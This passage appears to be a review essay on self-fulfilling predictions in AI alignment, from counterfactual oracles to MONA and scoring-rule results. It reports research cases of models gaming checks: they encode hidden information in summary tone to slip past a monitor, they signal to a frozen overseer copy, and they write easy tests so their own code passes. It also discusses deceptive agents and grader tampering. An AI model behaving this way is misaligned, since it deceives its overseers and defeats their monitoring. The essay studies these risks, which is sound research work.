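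Christiano gives a statistical argument for choosing the scored questions at random. If the system cannot predict the draw, the scored questions do not differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the scored questions must also behave well on the others. Training on old questions offers no such assurance, because a predictor may recognise them as old. But the argument covers only the oracle's answers, and the same answer can have different effects when the question is scored and when it is not, as the blind forecast did at the original bank.

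Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the grading system is a physical machine in the oracle's world. A capable oracle might tamper with it, so the designers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not favour tampering, and that the danger was in what kind of model training happened to produce. Wei Dai then compared two possible models. One tries to reduce the true distance between its answer and the outcome, while the other tries to reduce the number that the grading machine computes. Training cannot separate them because they behave identically in every training episode where nobody tampers. Even the first model might try to change the outcome to match its answer. Wei Dai concluded that the designers need a model that acts as if it could not influence the outcome even when it can,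 and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

The counterfactual oracle's guarantee concerns which answers earn reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument that the oracle is safe also assumes that it maximises reward. A trained network may have learned a different aim that led to the same answers in training.

### Why ordinary training may not reward manipulation

The counterfactual oracle's special design removes an incentive to manipulate. Abram Demski, another AI alignment theorist, asked how much of that incentive ordinary training creates. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* starts from the odd fact that when a belief and the world disagree, a learner changes the belief, although changing the world would reduce the error just as well. Demski calls a system that optimises through some of its channels of influence and ignores others a partial agent.

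The stop-gradient enters the discussion here, through Demski's example from game theory. A player's strategy affects the payoff by determining what the player does and, if opponents know the strategy, by influencing what they do. The payoff can be written as U(x, x), with one x for each effect. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best value for the first x while treating the second as given. A learning program does the same if it puts a stop-gradient on the second x. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known for going straight would win more often, but training with this stop-gradient does not push a learner towards acquiring that reputation.

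Demski argues that supervised learning has a similar blind spot even when no one designs it in. Suppose a distorted forecast on Monday raises that day's log loss by 0.02 but makes Tuesday's question much easier. Training on Monday's question weakens the parts of the network that caused the distortion, but training on Tuesday's question strengthens whatever parts produced the good answer, including some that played no role in the distortion. Demski calls these parts parasites because they benefit from the manipulation without being penalized for it.

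The same thing happens to a predictor that weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis starts with 90% of the weight and a parasite starts with 10%. The parasite gives the same answers as the manipulative hypothesis on Tuesdays but honest ones on Mondays. Each week, the parasite's weight relative to the manipulative hypothesis grows by a factor of e^0.02, or about 2%. The two have equal weight after 110 weeks, and eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to affect the published forecast. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection when it credits Monday's action with Tuesday's reward.

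The argument applies only to influence that runs from one question to another. A forecast of a bank run changes the answer to its own question, so any loss and gain from the influence fall on that same question and a parasite has nothing to exploit. Wei Dai made a related point in the comments, where Demski agreed that learning from one question at a time does not fully ensure that a system fits its beliefs to the world rather than the world to its beliefs. Evan Hubinger, later the lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, added that an agent with long-term aims could deceptively give short-sighted answers throughout training, a possibility that Demski's essay allows for.

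### Does the best-scoring prophecy win?

Some contributors to the Alignment Forum, the website that hosted much of this debate, thought influence on a single question was enough to make a predictor behave like an agent. In one example, a powerful model predicts the video from a camera in an AI laboratory whose staff consult its predictions. Two of the staff, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If Bob reads that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If he reads that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Both predictions are fixed points, and these contributors argued that the model would output the one whose outcome was easier to predict.

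That last step fails for a learner that improves through small corrections. Suppose a new product succeeds with probability 0.7 if its published chance of success is above one half, because investors then fund it, and with probability 0.01 otherwise. Both 0.7 and 0.01 are correct forecasts, but the second has a much lower expected Brier loss, 0.01 against 0.21. If a predictor starts at 0.6, products succeed 70% of the time, so small corrections move its forecast up to 0.7, where it stays, and never take it to 0.01.

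The laboratory argument was eventually withdrawn by its author for a similar reason. Suppose the model predicts Alice's denunciation 70% of the time and her support 30% of the time, and each happens whenever the model predicts it. The recorded outcomes then match the model's frequencies, so training does not favor changing them, even if support is much easier to predict in detail. The three-depositor bank showed that a predictor may have several fixed points to choose from, but ordinary training on the results is not enough to make it choose the one with the best score.

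### The dualist predictor

Demski turned these questions into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in October 2019. In the story, people building a machine that makes predictions on any subject realise that its answers will shape events once everybody consults it. They then disagree about whether it would learn to exploit this influence.

Two days later, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it would not. He called this default dualism. The machine's model of the world may include an object called Predict-O-Matic, which sits in an office and makes predictions, but the machine treats it as just another object, not as itself. Maxwell thought the machine would need special code, which he called an ego, to identify itself with that object.

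Maxwell imagines a machine that models the world coarsely and adds detail wherever the question requires it. If the question depends on what Predict-O-Matic will say next, the machine has to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. Either this process never finishes, or something interrupts it and substitutes a rough description based on Predict-O-Matic's track record. Maxwell sees no reason why either outcome would make the machine search for self-fulfilling answers.

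Maxwell illustrates such a search with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares are overvalued and will remain so for a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it would cause investors to sell, which would make the forecast wrong. Not wanting to look foolish, the analyst looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argues that a machine that maps data to predictions has no such wish and could publish a forecast that its own publication makes false.

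Maxwell also argued that the machine cannot take its forecast into account, because it does not know the forecast until it has finished making it. Demski replied that the machine doesn't need to know the forecast exactly, because it can become fairly predictable to itself and guess well what it is about to say. Demski also thought it mattered whether the machine explicitly searches for fixed points. If it does, something has to select among them, which gives the machine a way to shape the world. Otherwise, it may still converge on self-fulfilling forecasts, or it may keep producing inconsistent ones indefinitely.

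Hubinger objected that a dualist network would be more complex than necessary. If the training data contains enough information about the predictor that the network has to model it, the network holds two descriptions of the same process, one for making predictions and one for representing Predict-O-Matic. Machine learning tends to favour simple networks, and a network that used one description for both purposes would be simpler. Maxwell replied that a system doesn't automatically know how it works, just as having a brain doesn't make anyone a neuroscientist. Hubinger answered that people nonetheless have good models of themselves, and the two did not reach agreement. Their disagreement was about how much a network has to know about its own predictions to answer its training questions. A predictor trained only on events from before it existed might need to know very little.

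### Steering without a self

A commenter called Bunthut won the $100 that Maxwell had offered for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong. In Bunthut's example, the predictor is a metal box on a user's desk, but it does not recognise the box as itself. It believes that the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast will lead to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how carefully the user protects them, which depends on what the box says. The predictor therefore works out which forecasts would be self-fulfilling and picks the lowest, because people who don't trust their digital records use more paper, and so more paperclips. It reports this number, which turns out to be correct.

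This predictor has no interest in paperclips and has not recognised itself. It reports what it expects, yet publishes the number that a paperclip maximiser would have chosen. Its belief about the box must first come from somewhere, but checking its answers for accuracy will never correct that belief, because each answer is another case in which the box behaved as expected. Bunthut's example also avoids the regress, since the predictor needs only a rough description of the box, which is accurate because the predictor follows it.

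*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell's November 2019 follow-up, accepts that dualism is not enough and describes three more ways a predictor could reach a fixed point.

In the first, the predictor believes that some forecaster in the world is always right. This could be another system or, without the predictor recognising it, the predictor itself. When the predictor drafts a story about the future, it revises any part that conflicts with the rest. At the original bank, a draft in which the trusted forecaster announces a 30% risk contradicts the belief because the announcement doesn't match the outcome, so the predictor revises the announcement round by round until it does. In the comments, Maxwell became less sure that every revision would make the story more plausible, but still thought that a good search would tend to end at a fixed point. A predictor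 could get the same result by drafting a million stories with different announcements and discarding those in which the trusted forecaster is wrong.

The second involves a predictor that underestimates its computing power and simulates a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker one, until the innermost copy crashes. With no forecast from that copy, the one above it predicts what will happen without a forecast. The next copy up predicts what will happen if people read that prediction, and so on. For the original bank, the first prediction is 0.3, and the prediction five layers up is 0.59.

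The third requires only that users keep asking the same question and that the predictor has access to its last answer. Each new answer then takes into account the reaction to the previous one. Two predictors that have no information about themselves but receive each other's forecasts could converge in the same way.

All three explain how a predictor might come to model the effects of a forecast, and none requires it to favor one fixed point over another. In the story-drafting case, though, the starting draft and the order of revisions would determine whether the bank stayed calm or failed. Maxwell suggested asking the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its answer, and researchers developed this approach further in the following years.

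### Drift that nobody intends

In the replies to Maxwell's first post, Demski described a case in which neither the predictor nor its user searches for a fixed point. Someone regularly asks the predictor what they will do, and often does what it predicts. This makes their behaviour a little more regular. The predictor learns the new pattern, and its next predictions work better as suggestions.

Suppose a person eats lunch at café A on 60% of days and at café B on the rest. Every morning the machine names the likelier café, which is A. The person follows the prediction half of the time and otherwise goes by habit, so they now eat at A on 80% of days. As each new rate becomes habit, the share rises to 90% and then 95%. The uncertainty term in the Brier loss falls from 0.24 to 0.16, then 0.09, then 0.05. Demski thought that the machine and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither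 carries out alone. If the machine learns to anticipate the process, it may predict the end state directly, which moves part of the optimisation inside the machine.

Hiding a random sample of predictions would not prevent this drift. On mornings when the prediction is hidden, the person still acts from a habit that earlier predictions helped form, and the machine is rewarded for predicting that habit. Freezing the machine's parameters might not prevent the drift either, if the machine can consult an up-to-date record of the person's lunches.

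Vanessa Kosoy, also replying to Maxwell, gave a mathematical model. A machine asked for something long, such as the next president's inauguration speech, cannot list the probability of every possible text, so the sensible design is to output one sample from its distribution. Kosoy reduced this to two outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine does not model any effect of its predictions. It treats the probability of A as fixed and estimates it from the results.

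If the machine predicts B with frequency g, then B happens with frequency

g + 0.01(1 − g),

which is greater than g unless g is already 1. The machine sees B slightly more often than it predicted, raises its estimate and predicts B more often. Kosoy concludes that it converges to predicting B every time.

This result helps explain what happened to Alice and Bob. When both predictions are perfectly self-fulfilling, their frequencies stay at 70% and 30%. In Kosoy's model, one prediction fails 1% of the time, so the other takes over completely. The process therefore selects the forecasts that most reliably make themselves come true, even though the machine never represents its own influence.

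How quickly this happens depends on how the machine learns. If its developers retrain it only on the latest batch of results, the share of A predictions falls by 1% each round and halves in about 69 rounds. Kosoy's machine gives equal weight to its whole history, so each new result counts for less than the one before. Its expected share of A predictions falls roughly as n^−0.01, where n is the number of rounds, so n must grow by a factor of about 2^100 for the share to halve. The limit therefore has no practical importance for a machine like Kosoy's, but one retrained often on recent data could get close to it.

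### Fixed data and live data

The clearest agreement of 2019 came from an exchange between Maxwell and another commenter, Lukas Finnveden. Finnveden argued that training would favour a predictor that finds fixed points over a dualist, because the first predictor's predictions would come true and the dualist's would not. Maxwell replied that training can only favour what the dataset rewards. They then realised that they were discussing different situations. Finnveden had in mind a machine that predicts the future and learns from what happens next, while Maxwell meant one that learns from a fixed set of past cases and then stops learning. Finnveden agreed that Maxwell's kind of machine would probably end up "pretty dualistic", and Maxwell accepted that rewarding live predictions for being right could lead to fixed points.

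Maxwell had established that training a predictor with a training-only cut on fixed data creates no pressure to find self-fulfilling forecasts. The critics had established that the predictor might still make them. Even without a reward for its influence, Bunthut's predictor can do so if it holds a mistaken belief about a box that its own answers then make true. Kosoy described the possibility that one of the hypotheses inside a predictor is itself an agent with its own goals. It would predict accurately to gain weight, then wait for the right moment to make a prediction designed to change the world irreversibly. A training-only cut would not stop an agent that earned its weight on old questions and acted afterward.

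Maxwell also conceded that the distinction between fixed and live data is not always clear. If the fixed dataset includes the machine's earlier published predictions and what happened afterward, the machine might learn to make its predictions more self-fulfilling. A developer who trains each new version on a fresh copy of the web could include such records unintentionally.

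## What causal diagrams guarantee about a cut objective, 2020 to 2022

The contributors to the 2019 debate disagreed about when training creates pressure to influence events, but they had no definition of that pressure. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford defined it with causal influence diagrams, which had already been used to represent the counterfactual oracle as two copies of the world. The researchers could then prove which objectives create the pressure.

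### Forecast, event and score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams with three kinds of node. A decision node represents the agent's choice, a utility node the quantity it tries to maximise, and a chance node any other relevant variable. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses.

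When a newspaper publishes a forecast and later scores it against the result, the decision is the forecast, the chance node is the event and the utility is the score:

forecast → event → score

forecast → score

The forecast affects the score directly, because the score compares it with the event, and indirectly, because readers react to it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a similar diagram, with an extra node for the features, such as a bank's accounts, that shape both the forecast and the event. It treats publication as an intervention that sets the forecast to a chosen value, and the influence function f describes how the event responds.

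To isolate the indirect route, Everitt and colleagues use a thought experiment. Let the agent make its best decision, but let one variable X turn out as if the agent had made some other decision d. If U is the score, call the result U with X responding to d, or U_{X_d}. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

At the original bank, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best-scoring published forecast is 1, with an expected loss of 0.20. If the forecast of 1 is still the one scored, but depositors react as if they had read 0.3, the risk of a run is 0.45 and the expected loss rises to 0.55. The forecast of 1 scores well only because depositors react to it, so there is a control incentive on the run.

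The diagram alone shows whether such an incentive is possible, without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision d cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the two expectations are equal. Conversely, they show that whenever the path exists, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. Other choices may not. For example, if depositors never open a newspaper, the predictor has nothing to gain, even if the diagram includes an arrow for its influence on them.

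The requirement that the decision can reach X corrected an earlier definition. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation. Under the earlier definition, the program therefore had an incentive to bring about the resignation, even though it had no means of doing so.

### What the cut removes

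A training-only cut changes what the score compares the forecast with. The counterfactual oracle, for instance, earns its reward by forecasting what happens when nobody reads the answer:

forecast → event after publication

forecast → score ← event if nobody reads the forecast

The forecast still affects what happens after publication, but that event no longer affects the score, so no path runs from the forecast through the event to the score. The cut objective therefore creates no control incentive, and no policy scores better under it by influencing the event. A forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21 whether publication leaves the risk at 0.3, raises it to 0.45 or sets off a panic.

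Training on questions that have already resolved removes the arrow from forecast to event, which gives the same result. A stop-gradient fits the diagram less well, because the event in its loss still depends on the forecast. The diagram therefore describes one update at a time, treating the event as fixed at the value the current forecast produced. The next update starts from a different event.

Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Such a system can increase its reward by changing users' opinions so that they click more. In the redesigned system, the reward is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions.

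Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* works through an example where this helps. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves if they don't click on one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a system rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. The redesigned system is scored on the user's original opinions, under which five panda posts would get only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

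The guarantee is exact but narrow. It does not cover effects on the event that earn no score. It applies only to the scores in the diagram, not to a later step that selects predictors by some other score. It also describes the best policies for an objective, which may differ from what a trained network has learned to do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know which variables affect which to draw the diagram, and that the graph alone cannot show how strong an incentive is.

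### Cutting some routes and leaving others

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the cut to cases where a developer objects to only one kind of influence. They divide the world into robust parts, which the agent may use as a means to its ends, and delicate parts, which it should not use this way. Delicate parts are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. The paper's examples include people's political beliefs and the machinery that computes the reward.

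The developer picks a default action, ā, and works out how the delicate part Z would develop after it. The agent's actual action a then earns the score it would have received if Z had developed that way:

U(a, with Z as it would be after ā).

This is a path-specific objective, which keeps the arrows from the action to the robust parts and ignores those leading to Z. The paper proves that the agent has no control incentive on Z.

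If the delicate part is the run itself and the default is to publish nothing, this objective reproduces the counterfactual oracle, which answers 0.3. If the default were instead to publish 0.5, the event in the score would have a probability of 0.55, and that would be the best forecast.

The bank example can also illustrate a partial cut. Suppose the bank's reaction of 0.5p combines two effects: panic adds 0.7p to the risk of a run, and emergency lending by the central bank subtracts 0.2p. The newspaper doesn't want a predictor to exploit panic but sees no harm in it prompting a loan. With panic removed from the objective, the risk used in the score is 0.3 − 0.2p. A forecast of 0.25 would match that risk exactly, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.286, because a slightly exaggerated warning prompts more lending, which lowers the risk and makes the outcome easier to predict. The predictor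 still uses its influence on lending, which the developer left in the objective. Because the newspaper's readers do panic, the risk they actually face is 0.44.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. If the agent's objective instead assumes that the person stays on the path, it goes the long way, but it still takes the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident. So removing the incentive to control something need not stop an agent from noticing it.

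Applying this requires causal knowledge that may be hard to get. Experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one time step, so Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulation or further assumptions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that even the ordinary influence function cannot in general be identified from records of features, forecasts and outcomes if every past forecast was a fixed function of the features. A newspaper that always calculated its forecast from a bank's accounts couldn't tell how much of a later run on the bank came from weak accounts and how much from the forecast. Some randomness in the published forecasts would fix this, as would certain other conditions, such as forecasts that come in coarse steps while the underlying risk varies smoothly.

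### Influence that earns nothing

A predictor with no control incentive on an event may still influence it greatly. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast p of each bank's risk of failure, and publication raises that risk from q to q + 0.5p. Under the cut objective the best forecast is q, so the risk after publication is 1.5q. A sound bank goes from 2% to 3%, and a weak one from 50% to 75%. Anyone who looked only at the results would see the newspaper raising risk most for the banks closest to failure, even though it earns no reward for this systematic influence.

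Armstrong and Gorman (2021) made this criticism of the redesigned recommender in *Counterfactual control incentives*. Their example is a mobile game that chooses a new player's opponent. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashy and expensive, and a player who loses to someone with the flashy sword will overrate it and buy it. A game rewarded for the purchases the player would make with their original ranking of the swords gains nothing from this trick, because the player would buy the cheaper one. That holds if the match affects the ranking separately from everything else the player learns. If the player's general knowledge of the game also carries information about the ranking, the trick can earn reward through that knowledge, and the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the ranking. The diagram's creators replied that they agreed about side effects, and that they had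 added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make clear that it covers only influence used as a means.

Whether unrewarded influence is safe depends on what is being influenced. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. Bank depositors who rush to withdraw their money whenever they see a worrying number are an unstable case.

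To show the difference, they simulated a recommender that shows 10 types of article to 10 types of user, who grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but considerable drift remained. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. The authors say that stability is hard to prove and that earlier proposals of this kind had relied on it implicitly.

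A cut objective can also leave ties between outputs. If the predictor reports one probability under a proper scoring rule, the objective has a single best answer. But if a newspaper also prints the predictor's explanation and only the probability is scored, every explanation scores the same, including one written to cause a panic. The cut removes any reward for choosing that explanation but adds no penalty.

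### Selection that the diagram leaves out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how an incentive can return after a developer seems to have removed it. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour given ample capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. Many training methods leave the incentive to influence the world present but hidden, so changing the algorithm can reveal it without changing the loss.

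Their main example of such a change is population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop ranks them by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The learners' own training may be entirely short-sighted, but the outer loop keeps those that perform well, whatever the reason.

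The authors built two deliberately simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. Predicting just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected error in the current round and removes the first number's entire variance from the expected error in the next. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to reduce error later.

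The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. The agents are trained to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should defect, and cooperating counts as a failure.

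Learners trained with standard gradient methods and no outer loop almost always passed both tests. Those trained with population-based training often failed when the population was large. Failures became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000 learners and as the intervals between selections got shorter. Demski's argument about parasites would explain why learners trained with standard gradient methods passed, but an outer loop copies whole learners, so it rewards a distortion that initially hurts performance together with its later benefit.

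Failures occurred even when the outer loop selected after every round, so it didn't need to look further ahead than the learners. In a population of cooperators earning 0, a learner that starts defecting earns 0.5 and gets copied. One round later it faces its own defection, earns −0.5 and drops below the learners that still cooperate, so defection keeps failing to take over.

A learner can also fail without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Because an agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −0.5. This correlation can make cooperation look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. They had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, so it shows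 that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. If a learner invests in the future, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, and the one that invested falls in the ranking. Swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level seen without an outer loop, although the smallest populations, with selection after every round, still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also fixed Q-learning in every run.

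Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in users' interests in a more complicated simulation, the recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later reused. In that simulation, population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner but changed users' interests faster and further, and the effect appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%. Farquhar and colleagues explain that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because each learner eventually returns to environments it has already influenced, and that the copies become less alike over time. In their own runs, swapping slowed the drift at first, then increased it because it made the recommender more accurate.

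Swapping could not help in the bank example, because the benefit of announcing a run comes on the same question as the announcement and so cannot pass to another predictor. An ordinary selection step can also favor influence without any gradient rewarding it. Suppose a developer trains many predictors on resolved questions, where blind, fixed-point and steering predictors all score the same. The developer then publishes forecasts from each and keeps the predictor with the lowest Brier loss. Their expected losses at the original bank are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20, so the developer keeps the steering predictor. If each predictor covered its own set of about 420 such banks, the gap between the fixed-point and steering predictors would be twice its standard error.

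The theorem still holds in this case, but the diagram was incomplete. A complete diagram would include the published event, the live score and the decision about which predictor to keep, with a path running through all three. Hudson lists economic competition as another such pressure, which is harder to diagram or control. Readers who switch to the newspaper with the best record are selecting predictors by live score, whatever the developers intended.

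### From incentives to what an agent does

An incentive is a property of a decision problem, and later work tried to connect it to the agent itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire even if the car's destruction were already guaranteed.

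The steering predictor forecasts that a bank run is certain, which raises the risk of one to 0.8. By this definition it intended to raise the risk, because if a forecast of 0.8 were also guaranteed to produce a risk of 0.8, that forecast would have an expected loss of 0.16 instead of 0.20, and the predictor would have no reason to exaggerate. The counterfactual oracle publishes a forecast of 0.3, which raises the risk to 0.45. This increase is a side effect, because the oracle is scored on a bank whose depositors don't see the forecast, so a forecast of 0.2 would score no better if it were also guaranteed to raise the risk to 0.45.

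Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as the test for a control incentive. Both require a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility, but for intention the diagram has to describe the world as the agent believes it to be. They borrow a philosophical example in which Louis, driving to kill his uncle, nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he took them for two different people. Bunthut's predictor makes a similar mistake about the box on the desk, so by this definition it does not intend the extra paperclips, but its lack of intention does not help its users.

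Researchers usually cannot read an agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour. They change the environment so that the outcome is guaranteed, then check whether the agent acts differently. The two versions agree if the agent still acts optimally after such changes and adapts only to gain utility. They used the behavioural version on reinforcement-learning agents and language models, though a trained network is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

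The most direct test of whether removing a control incentive changes learned behaviour came from Google DeepMind. In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on two-step tasks. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has one on all of them.

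In one task, a model first rewrote a loan application as a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the monitor's penalties but scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in the application made no difference to its performance. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only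 in whether the reward for the decision could reinforce the summary.

A coding task gave a similar result. Models wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but very easy, and programs that failed better tests. Models trained with MONA wrote programs that did much better on tests the models had not written.

These experiments are good evidence that cutting a path can change what a network learns, at least when training covers the relevant situation. They also show that the path can easily return. In one variation on the loan task, the overseer's approval came from passing the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and scoring the result. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. The same could happen if a newspaper scored its forecasts against a simulation of how its readers would react, instead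 of scoring them live.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee behaviour. A model that has acquired aims of its own could still pursue a plan that this training never rewarded. A network's earlier habits can also affect what it does, as an accident in the loan experiment showed. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality openly. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still kept nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before their training began, and that this shaped what it tried. A language model trained to forecast would likewise start with whatever it had learned from human writing about self-fulfilling forecasts.

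## Where a predictor with a stop-gradient settles, 2023

Each new forecast changes the event that the next update starts from, so causal diagrams describe a stop-gradient one update at a time. They do not show where many updates lead. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Emery Cooper published two linked results that do. First, a forecaster that counts its own effect on the event will usually misreport its beliefs, even when an honest forecast exists. Second, with a stop-gradient in front of the event, a forecaster can settle only at a fixed point.

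### When a forecaster counts its own effect

Oesterheld and colleagues start from a standard way of writing strictly proper scoring rules. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probability is p, and let g(p) be the slope of G. If the event has probability q, the expected score of forecast p is

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a strictly convex curve. For the Brier loss with its sign flipped, so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1.

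Publishing the forecast makes q equal to f(p). As p rises, the expected score then changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second is the gain from moving the event. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best-scoring forecast only if the second term is zero there too. This requires either that small changes in the forecast have no effect at that point, or that G is flat there, which for the Brier score happens at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family of reactions, the probability that either condition holds at a fixed point is zero.

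Changing to another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove the problem. For every such rule, and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction that has that probability as its only fixed point but under which a different forecast has a better expected score. In such a reaction, the probability of the event follows the forecast almost exactly. For example, suppose a forecast p makes the probability of a run f(p) = 0.03 + 0.95p, whose only fixed point is 0.6. The honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Forecasting a run with certainty raises its probability to 0.98 and has an expected loss of 0.02.

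How large can the misreport be? At a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms cancel, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier essay from the same project, bounds the gap between forecast and truth for a single probability. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the gap is at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score, including for forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. For the original bank, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, L is 0.5, so a Brier-scored forecast can miss by at most 0.25. The steering forecast of 1 misses by 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.82 and the risk after publication is about 0.71. This error is smaller because a forecast of 1 receives an infinite penalty when the event doesn't happen, but the newspaper still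 exaggerates the risk by 11 percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear reactions. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. These are toy reactions, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a real forecaster would stray, but they do suggest that the bank example isn't a rare exception.

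### Choosing a better scoring rule

Given the formula for the gap, one way to narrow it is to choose a rule that makes g(p)/g′(p) small everywhere. An exponential rule with g(p) = e^(Kp) makes this ratio 1/K. For the original bank, setting K = 50 lowers the best-scoring forecast to 0.62 and the true risk to 0.61.

But this rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. With K = 50, the same small error lowers the expected reward about 4,000 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2, so a network trained this way might hardly learn to forecast the middle of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a comparably tight guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. With three or more outcomes, the repair fails because, for a given strength of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can exclude.

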